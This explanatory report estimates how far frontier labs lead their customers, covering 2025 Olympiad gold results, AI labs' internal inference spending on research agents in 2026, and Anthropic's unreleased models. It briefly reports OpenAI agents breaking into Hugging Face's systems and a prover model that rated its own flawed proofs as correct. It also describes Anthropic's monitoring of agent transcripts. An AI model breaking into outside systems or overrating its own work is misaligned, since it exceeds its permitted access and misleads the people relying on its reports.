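Neither company's announcements gave a cost, a token count or the number of attempts it ran in parallel. The time limit gives little indication of the total computing used, because it restricts how long a system runs, not how many copies run at once. A thousand copies working for four and a half hours do 4,500 hours of work. The official grading didn't verify the amount of computing either. Emily Riehl's Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including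 the amount of computing and any human involvement.

Riehl also objected to comparing the systems with students. AI models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which she likened to several students working separately and handing in only their best proof. Google's parallel thinking is close to this, and OpenAI's posts don't rule it out. Her objection matters less for measuring a lab's lead, since a lab that needs a thousand copies of a model to solve a problem can still solve it. But a gold medal is weak evidence of what one ordinary run of either model could do.

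The proofs seem sound. A coordinator who read some of both companies' solutions wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that they looked complete, though OpenAI's were oddly worded. As far as the coordinator knew, nobody had posted the prompts.

Outsiders learned about this capability almost as soon as the labs did. Brown wrote that people at a frontier lab usually know what is possible months before anyone else, but that this result was new enough to surprise many researchers at OpenAI. So only the method and the budget were hidden, although AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) used OpenAI's model as an example of capability confined to a lab.

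### Google's faster and slower versions

On 1 August 2025, Google began offering Deep Think to subscribers of AI Ultra, a plan that cost $249.99 a month according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, first announced it as the model that had won gold. He then corrected himself in a post that Willison recorded, saying that subscribers were getting a faster variation that was better suited to daily use.

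Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) reports that the model that reached gold level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad "takes hours to reason about complex math problems". The version sold to subscribers was faster and reached bronze level on the same Olympiad in Google's internal tests. Google gave the gold-level model to a small group of mathematicians and academics, and limited subscribers to a fixed number of prompts a day.

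Ord's argument about inference for customers assumed that people with more money could buy better answers. Here the seller set the limit, and a subscriber willing to pay ten times as much for the slower version could not buy it.

A later Google paper, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), measured the difference more finely than the labels "gold" and "bronze" do. It introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, and human experts graded the proofs. The 30 basic problems go up to medium Olympiad difficulty. The 30 advanced ones imitate complete Olympiads, and IMO medallists wrote 18 of them from scratch.

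| System | Basic problems | Advanced problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in a harness by Huang and Yang | 69.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Deep Think, as sold in August 2025 | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Deep Think, gold-level version | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The two versions of Deep Think scored 5 points apart on the basic problems but 28 points apart on the advanced ones, so a subscriber who tried the product on moderately hard maths would have seen little sign of a stronger version.

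The budget may not account for all 28 points. Google called the product a "variation" of the gold-level model and didn't say whether the two shared the same weights, or whether the product kept the extra training and the hints. The best evidence for a large budget effect is a chart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), which shows the July 2025 version's score on the advanced problems climbing steadily with inference computing. The gold-level model would therefore have scored much lower if Google had stopped it early, and subscribers may have been getting roughly that shortened version.

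In the same chart, a version from January 2026 scored higher than the July version at every budget, which shows a gap due to the model alone. At the largest budget, the January version reached about 90%. By then the lab had surpassed its own gold-medal system in both model and inference budget.

In 2025, the products that used the most inference best showed what a large budget could achieve, but they were also the hardest for outsiders to test. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI had to enter the FrontierMath problems by hand in Google's app because Google offered no API for Deep Think. Google's researchers tried to run xAI's top product, Grok 4 Heavy, on 400 short-answer problems using several paid accounts, and gave up after getting 117 responses.

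### How the capability spread

Before the month was over, two outside researchers, Huang and Yang, reported the same exam score in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. They wrote that their harness had solved five of the six problems with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, apparently describing the same work, mentions a bit more human help, such as a suggestion to proceed by induction. The harness scored only 24.8% on the advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, so it matched the labs on one exam but not the general ability of Google's gold-level version.

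In November 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a much closer match, DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reported that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, the same score as the two labs' systems. DeepSeek's own experts judged the proofs.

DeepSeek first trained a checker to identify correct proofs. Human experts scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the checker learned to give the same scores. Because a checker can give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors, DeepSeek trained a second model to judge whether the reported errors were real.

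The proof-writing model had a further weakness. When it reviewed its own work, it tended to call the work correct even when the checker easily found mistakes. DeepSeek trained this out by rewarding honest reviews as well as good proofs. For a properly formatted answer, the reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own score × quality of its own review)

so the model could earn something by admitting that its proof was flawed.

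For each problem, the final system wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each of them 64 times. It kept the 64 best, wrote eight revisions of each in response to particular reviews, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 reviews, for at most 16 rounds. If every revision also got 64 reviews, a problem that went through all 16 rounds took about 8,000 proofs and half a million reviews. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published anything this specific when they announced their results, so these figures are a useful indication of how much computing a gold medal might take, though they don't show that OpenAI's and Google's systems needed as much.

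DeepSeek's model scored 61.9% on the advanced problems, close to the 65.7% of Google's gold-level version. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a somewhat lower score of 57.7% in a reproduction of the run. The paper's own model, which has a tenth as many active parameters as DeepSeek's (the weights used for each token), improved from 40.7% to 53.4% over five rounds of writing, checking and revising.

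Google's customers waited longer for a version with a claimed gold-level result. When Gemini 3 Deep Think went on sale on 4 December 2025, Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, wrote only that it built on the gold-medal variants. Google first claimed a gold-level result for a version on sale when it announced an upgrade for AI Ultra subscribers in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Business Today's *Google upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think to tackle real world scientific problems* (2026) dates the upgrade to mid-February 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company ran the Olympiad problems four times, averaged the results and had independent experts judge the proofs. A 9 March leaderboard reproduced in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives Gemini 3 Deep Think 76.7% on the advanced problems, 11 points above the original gold-level system.

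Customers could also reach this level with a better harness. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (February 2026) describes one that organises off-the-shelf Gemini models. Its best run beat the 2025 gold-level version on the advanced problems, but an automatic grader produced most of the scores, so the comparison is less reliable than one graded entirely by human experts.

OpenAI said in July 2025 that it didn't plan to release anything with this level of maths ability "for several months". GPT-5, released a few weeks later, scored 20.0% on the advanced problems, slightly below the older o3. The best OpenAI model on the March 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Thinking at its high setting, scored 35.7%, about the same as the model Google had offered subscribers since August 2025. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.2 at an extra-high setting, which the leaderboard doesn't list and which may have scored higher. By September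 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was solving open Erdős problems, OpenAI's products had almost certainly passed Olympiad gold level.

| Date | What became available | Who could use it | Months after the July 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's harness, level with the labs on the exam but far behind on the advanced problems | Anyone with access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 1 |
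| 1 August 2025 | Google's gold-level Deep Think | A small group of mathematicians and academics | Under half a month |
| 1 August 2025 | Google's faster, bronze-level Deep Think | AI Ultra subscribers | Below the July result |
| November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 with a large search | Anyone with enough computing | About 4 |
| February 2026 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, gold level by Google's tests | AI Ultra subscribers | Almost 7 |
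| February 2026 | A better harness around off-the-shelf Gemini models | Anyone who builds the harness | About 7 |
| Between March and September 2026 | An OpenAI product at a similar level | OpenAI's customers | Roughly 8 to 14, or less if the extra-high setting was good enough |

People who wanted a finished product waited about seven months for Google's and probably longer for OpenAI's. Outsiders who built their own systems were faster. Huang and Yang reported the same exam score within the month, using a model already on sale. After about four months, DeepSeek had published a model that came close to Google's gold-level version on the advanced problems too. Keeping its best system private doesn't stop others from catching up, so a lab's release schedule is a poor guide to how long its lead will last.

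### Why other capabilities may lag differently

Winning gold in 2025 was a narrower achievement than it sounds. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that none of the five solved problems required anything that existing models hadn't already shown. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest, but in 2025 the obvious approach solved it. Problem 6 required nearly every skill at once, and neither lab's system solved it. If the exam had included two problems like Problem 6, both labs might have missed gold in July, and the lag would have had a different starting point.

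The later results are also harder to trust than the original ones, because the problems and solutions were public by then. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, puts a warning next to any model released after the contest, since it might have trained on the answers. The new problems in IMO-ProofBench reduce this risk, though Google wrote the benchmark and published it in November 2025, before the later models came out. Some later claims also had no human graders. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), for example, graded its Olympiad proofs automatically, using reference solutions and marking guidelines that former gold medallists had prepared.

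Olympiad proofs are harder to grade than most benchmark answers because, as Brown pointed out, they run to several pages and take experts hours to mark. But every problem has a known solution, and experts broadly agree on what a complete proof looks like, so DeepSeek could collect 17,503 competition problems and train a checker on expert scores for a sample of the resulting proofs. Nobody has a comparable supply of graded examples for running a research programme or planning a company's strategy, so a competitor couldn't use the same method to catch up in that kind of work.

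Even within mathematics, a bigger budget helps less on less familiar problems. Google's January 2026 version of Deep Think reached about 90% on the advanced Olympiad problems but only about 38% at best on Google's set of PhD-level exercises, where its score rose unevenly with more computing. Luong and Mirrokni explain that research mathematics draws on techniques from a vast literature, where a model's training data is thin and its understanding often superficial. Their research agent Aletheia, built on Deep Think, searches the web for relevant work and checks its own solutions. It scored about 46% on the exercises, and on the Olympiad problems it slightly outscored Deep Think with less computing.

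## Agents doing research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI and Google announced their Olympiad results in July 2025, neither said how much compute it had used. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on their staff's day-to-day inference use. The figures mostly concern coding agents, which write and run programs, start experiments and report back to the researcher who launched them. These figures are the best first-hand evidence on internal inference budgets, but each company chose what to count and counted it itself.

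### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calls everyone in that organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its metrics cover most but not all of their agent use.

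OpenAI also added up how long its agents ran, and found that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The agent hours include those of subagents, which agents start to handle parts of a task. They measure running time, not output, so three hours spent on a dead end count as much as three hours spent fixing a bug.

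An earlier OpenAI report, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), found that median use of Codex, the company's coding agent, was 56 times higher in the research department in June 2026 than in November 2025. Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's spending then stayed at about $150 to $165 a day into July and climbed to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he's right, price explains part of the jump, since Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But spending roughly quadrupled, so the median researcher would still have been using about twice as many tokens.

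In November, OpenAI updated the figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, the median was $2,400 a day, up 62% in a month, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, up 105%. A summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agent time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

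OpenAI measured how often the agents succeeded by having another AI agent classify past tasks by outcome and by how long each would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The September report had also counted successes in which a person stepped in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

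An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can save a researcher a lot of time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At March's 23% success rate, handing the task to the agent saves about 11 minutes on average. At October's 46%, it saves about 53 minutes. If checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses time at both rates. Checking also limited the value of repeated attempts at maths problems, and research work rarely has a checker as reliable as Lean.

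Success rates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but on only 35% of tasks that involved launching a run, 29% that involved building environments to train or test models, and 25% that involved writing code for inference and serving. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

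Some of the clearest changes were in routine support. Researchers posted less often in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because few people came. High-level planning still accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. Staff told OpenAI that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come mostly from people, though one researcher in pretraining, the first stage of training, credited an agent with important ideas.

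### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published its figures on 17 September, using a prototype R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading".

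By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. A model that rates AI work too highly would raise the percentage in every month, but this bias could hardly explain a rise from less than 1% to 26% unless it also changed over that time.

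The index also measures shares of work, which may not match shares of progress. If Claude does a thousand small analyses that nobody would otherwise have had time for, the AI-led share of work goes up even if none of them affects the next model.

Anthropic's other main figure is about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they run around the clock, they do 90,000 agent-workdays a day. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, that would take about 29,000 researchers, far more than Anthropic has. So either its staff use many more agents per person than OpenAI's or the companies count differently. For example, Anthropic could be counting agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish. The figure doesn't include the agents' cost, so the two companies' inference budgets can't be compared directly.

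At Anthropic, software checks the agents' actions before they take effect, and a slower system reviews the transcripts afterwards. That system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, so it seems to review 50 to 100 million a week. People read roughly 50 of the highest-priority cases.

### The same use at a customer's prices

The table projects OpenAI's figures across 250 working days. The September amounts come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The August amounts are minimums.

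| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Median, per working year | 90th percentile, per day | 90th percentile, per working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | $600 | $150,000 | $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| September | $1,500 | $375,000 | $11,000 | $2.75 million |
| October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

Someone on a $200-a-month plan pays $2,400 a year, as much as the median OpenAI researcher used in a day in October. An API customer can come closer to researchers' level of use. Epoch AI spent about $220,000 on all of Astra's attempts at the 68 Erdős problems, which a researcher at the 90th percentile would have used in ten days. The median researcher's daily usage would have paid for eight attempts at Epoch's official limit of $300 per conjecture.

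In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) The multiple depends on which employee is compared with which customer. By October's figures, the median researcher used about 250 times what a $200-a-month subscriber pays, and the 90th percentile about 2,400 times. Compared with a $20-a-month plan, the multiples are ten times higher. Wildeford's number is therefore plausible for a heavy user at a lab compared with an ordinary subscriber, but it's wrong for a company that buys tokens through the API, because such a company can spend as much per person as OpenAI does.

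Few companies seem willing to spend this much on AI. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use more AI, and then introduced spending caps. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks. A company that gave a hundred engineers the October median would pay $60 million a year at list prices.

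All these comparisons use API prices rather than OpenAI's internal costs, which The Rundown AI notes the company doesn't disclose. API prices have to cover staff, idle chips and profit as well as computing. Subscribers pay a flat fee for a limited amount of use, so those who use their full allowance may get tokens worth more than the fee at API prices. That would make the multiples above too high for them.

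A lab's costs can also change while its list prices stay the same. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped improve its serving software, reducing the cost of running its models for customers by 20%. OpenAI's first custom chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems it was compared with, and the company planned to start using it by the end of the year.

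The cost of internal use also depends on whether the lab has spare capacity. Suppose some tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to produce. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a researcher who uses those tokens costs the company $4. If customers are waiting for every token, the same use costs $10, because the company loses the sale. In a shortage, the API price may be a fair estimate of the cost of internal use.

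### What a customer can't buy

Capacity seems to have been short. In May 2026, Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. When capacity is short, a lab can serve its own agents first, while a customer who could pay for 30,000 agents might not find a provider able to run them all at once.

Customers also can't buy access to unreleased models. OpenAI researchers used Astra before customers could, and Anthropic used several unreleased models in-house, including one codenamed Model 2. The Rundown AI points out that early access also gives researchers time to work out how to use a model before anyone else has it. Customers who get the model months later have to learn this from scratch.

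OpenAI gave a rare direct look at one such model in late November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of its models over several years. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Ord also worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Still, the figures suggest that in November OpenAI had a model gap as well as a budget gap.

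### Whether research goes faster

Labs could get little for this spending. OpenAI reports that its researchers were writing more code and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. But it also says its available computing had grown a lot since 2025, and people with more chips can run more experiments without help from agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics. As agents take over the work they do well, researchers spend more of their time on what agents do badly, and that work limits the pace of progress.

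In its June report, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offered evidence from its own work instead. One finding, according to The Decoder, was that human code review had become the bottleneck.

The main evidence was that contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He stressed that this was his own opinion and others at METR disagreed.

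A simple formula shows how such an argument can work. (It's an illustration and not necessarily one of Kwa's models.) Economists often assume that two inputs combine as

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the importance of code. If a is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. If a is one third, it gives exactly twice the output. The conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which Kwa assumes. If half the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the output only doubles even with a at one half.

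Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and noted its own earlier finding that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. In July, METR wrote that better evidence is scarce because experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very hard to run accurately, and because the available benchmarks often use textbook problems, which an agent could solve without being able to improve a highly optimised frontier system.

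Even a reliable survey of individuals wouldn't settle how much faster the company makes progress. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes this estimate. Its guess is that progress would double once staff worked about five times faster, and it cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the figure at around eight. The post also casts doubt on whether the fourfold gain was real.

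These disagreements were still unresolved in August. Anthropic said in its risk report that month that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

An outside assessment by METR then gave a higher figure. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. On 5 November, it reported an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR also concluded that the public version of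 the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

From October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on AECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. An analyst who relied on public models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

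METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, it said, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

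Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's judgment is still better evidence than a company's claim about itself, because METR saw the data and reached a higher number than Anthropic published.

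Individual staff claimed much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. If Redwood's guess is right, the company's pace doubles when each person becomes five times as productive, so METR's estimate would still make sense even if the staff's real gain was less than half of what they reported.

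A more careful OpenAI survey asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, when asked separately, 30% of its computing. Preferring six colleagues with agents to ten without implies that agents make each person at least about 1.7 times as productive (10 divided by 6). The trade is hypothetical, and people may hesitate to give up colleagues, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate for the company than to a twelvefold gain.

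OpenAI's own models seem to be improving only slightly faster than before. Its internal version of Epoch's index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, though some of the difference may come from using two versions of the index. A large increase in agent use inside OpenAI has therefore coincided with a small increase in measured progress. Either the gains take longer to reach released models, or the agents mostly do work that wasn't limiting the company's progress.

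The writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI will soon improve itself without people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses task data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of the tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he criticises had predicted.

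Part of the discrepancy arises because METR defines task length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Naam also notes that real requests are messier than benchmark tasks, which evaluators choose partly because a program can grade them.

Naam writes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up with the leaders. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Their finding could be consistent with METR's result, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute and not in other inputs, such as staff or compute for experiments.

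Naam's numbers and METR's are also compatible because an assistant can be useful without succeeding 80% of the time, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A loop without people would need much higher reliability on long tasks, because nobody would catch the failures. The evidence supports a speed-up at Anthropic, probably near a doubling, but it doesn't show that the process could sustain itself without people. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

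### Where the computing goes

Both labs have enough chips that internal agents use only a small share of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably more than a million. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

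October's figures allow a rough estimate of the agents' share of that $50 billion. If researchers' daily spending follows a lognormal distribution, which fits many quantities with a few very large values, a median of $2,400 and a 90th percentile of $23,000 imply an average of about $11,000 a day. Every thousand researchers would then use about $2.8 billion of inference in a working year, or 6% of the total. The share would be lower if OpenAI's costs are well below its API prices and higher if the research organisation has several thousand members. The estimate also leaves out the experiments that agents launch, which use chips without adding to the token bill.

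OpenAI's researchers could each be using hundreds of thousands of dollars of inference a year, and people who track only the company's total computing might not notice. Ord made the same point about concentrating inference on a few important tasks.

Anthropic reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, it devoted about 6% of its AI research and development computing to safety work. For the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that computing is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on people.

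OpenAI's most informative figure on how a lab divides its computing came from restrictions it placed on its own work. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra might have hacking abilities that its safety policy classes as critical, and it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments.

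In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. These percentages imply that Astra-class work's share of the chips in these workloads fell from about a quarter before the new rules to about a tenth afterwards.

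The figure covers one week and one kind of training. The starting point was also unusual, because OpenAI had been using most of the earlier Astra allocation to test its new security measures. But the substitution makes sense, because a lab that has committed to paying for chips has good reason to keep them busy. The chips that moved stayed in OpenAI's own training experiments and didn't go to customers. Restricting one model slowed the work on that model but hardly reduced the company's research computing. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what labs do with the computing that new controls free up.

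## Anthropic's Mythos and Model 2: models used in-house before or instead of release

In 2026, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos for more than three months before the public could buy a model like it. They also used Model 2, a slightly stronger model that Anthropic had no plans to sell. Customers without an invitation couldn't get either model at any price, so both are examples of a model gap.

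### How Mythos reached customers

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos in-house on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, online notes on the company's documentation. Outsiders learned about the model a month later because Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public by default, accidentally exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included two drafts of an announcement, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Anthropic wrote in the drafts that the model was larger and more intelligent than its Opus models, until then its most powerful, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Fortune broke the story, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers.

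Without the leak, the lead might have stayed hidden until 7 April, when Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. System cards are long documents on a model's abilities and risks, and this was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't putting on general sale. Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave technology and cybersecurity firms access to the model so they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them.

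Anthropic released a model of this class to general customers in June. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5, which anyone can buy, has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 is still available by invitation only, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog.

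| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model | Days since in-house use began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic deployed an early version in-house | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| Late March | Draft announcements leaked | Staff and selected test customers | About 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Staff and Project Glasswing firms | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone for Fable 5, invited organisations for Mythos 5 | 105 |

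The 105 days measure how long customers waited for a comparable model, since Anthropic put a newer model on sale instead of Mythos Preview. People who want the model's full hacking ability are still waiting. In September Anthropic released 5.1 versions of both configurations, which it says have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it has released.

How much customers missed in those 105 days depends on what else they could buy. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on AECI than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much. But Naam sees much of this progress as catching up. When he converted the scores to Epoch's public scale, Claude came out only slightly ahead of OpenAI's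 models, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether the conversion means much. If Naam is right, customers willing to switch to OpenAI missed little in general ability. In hacking, though, Anthropic claimed in the leaked drafts to be far ahead of every other model.

Mythos was better partly because it was bigger, but Anthropic also credited research advances. It said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. If the claim is true, Anthropic's lead in February didn't come from its own heavy use of agents, though its later leads might.

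### Cost, safety and competition

In the leaked drafts, Anthropic wrote that the model was very expensive to run and would be very expensive for customers, and that the company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". This is good evidence that cost was one reason for the delay. But a company can charge a high price for an expensive model, as OpenAI did with o1-pro. A lab with too few chips might still hold it back, because a popular new model would take capacity away from existing customers.

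Cost doesn't explain who got access. Anthropic chose firms that could use the model to fix software, and the leaked drafts already described an early-access group that would start with cybersecurity. In June the company put Fable 5 on general sale but kept Mythos 5 restricted, even though the two are configurations of one model and should cost about the same to run.

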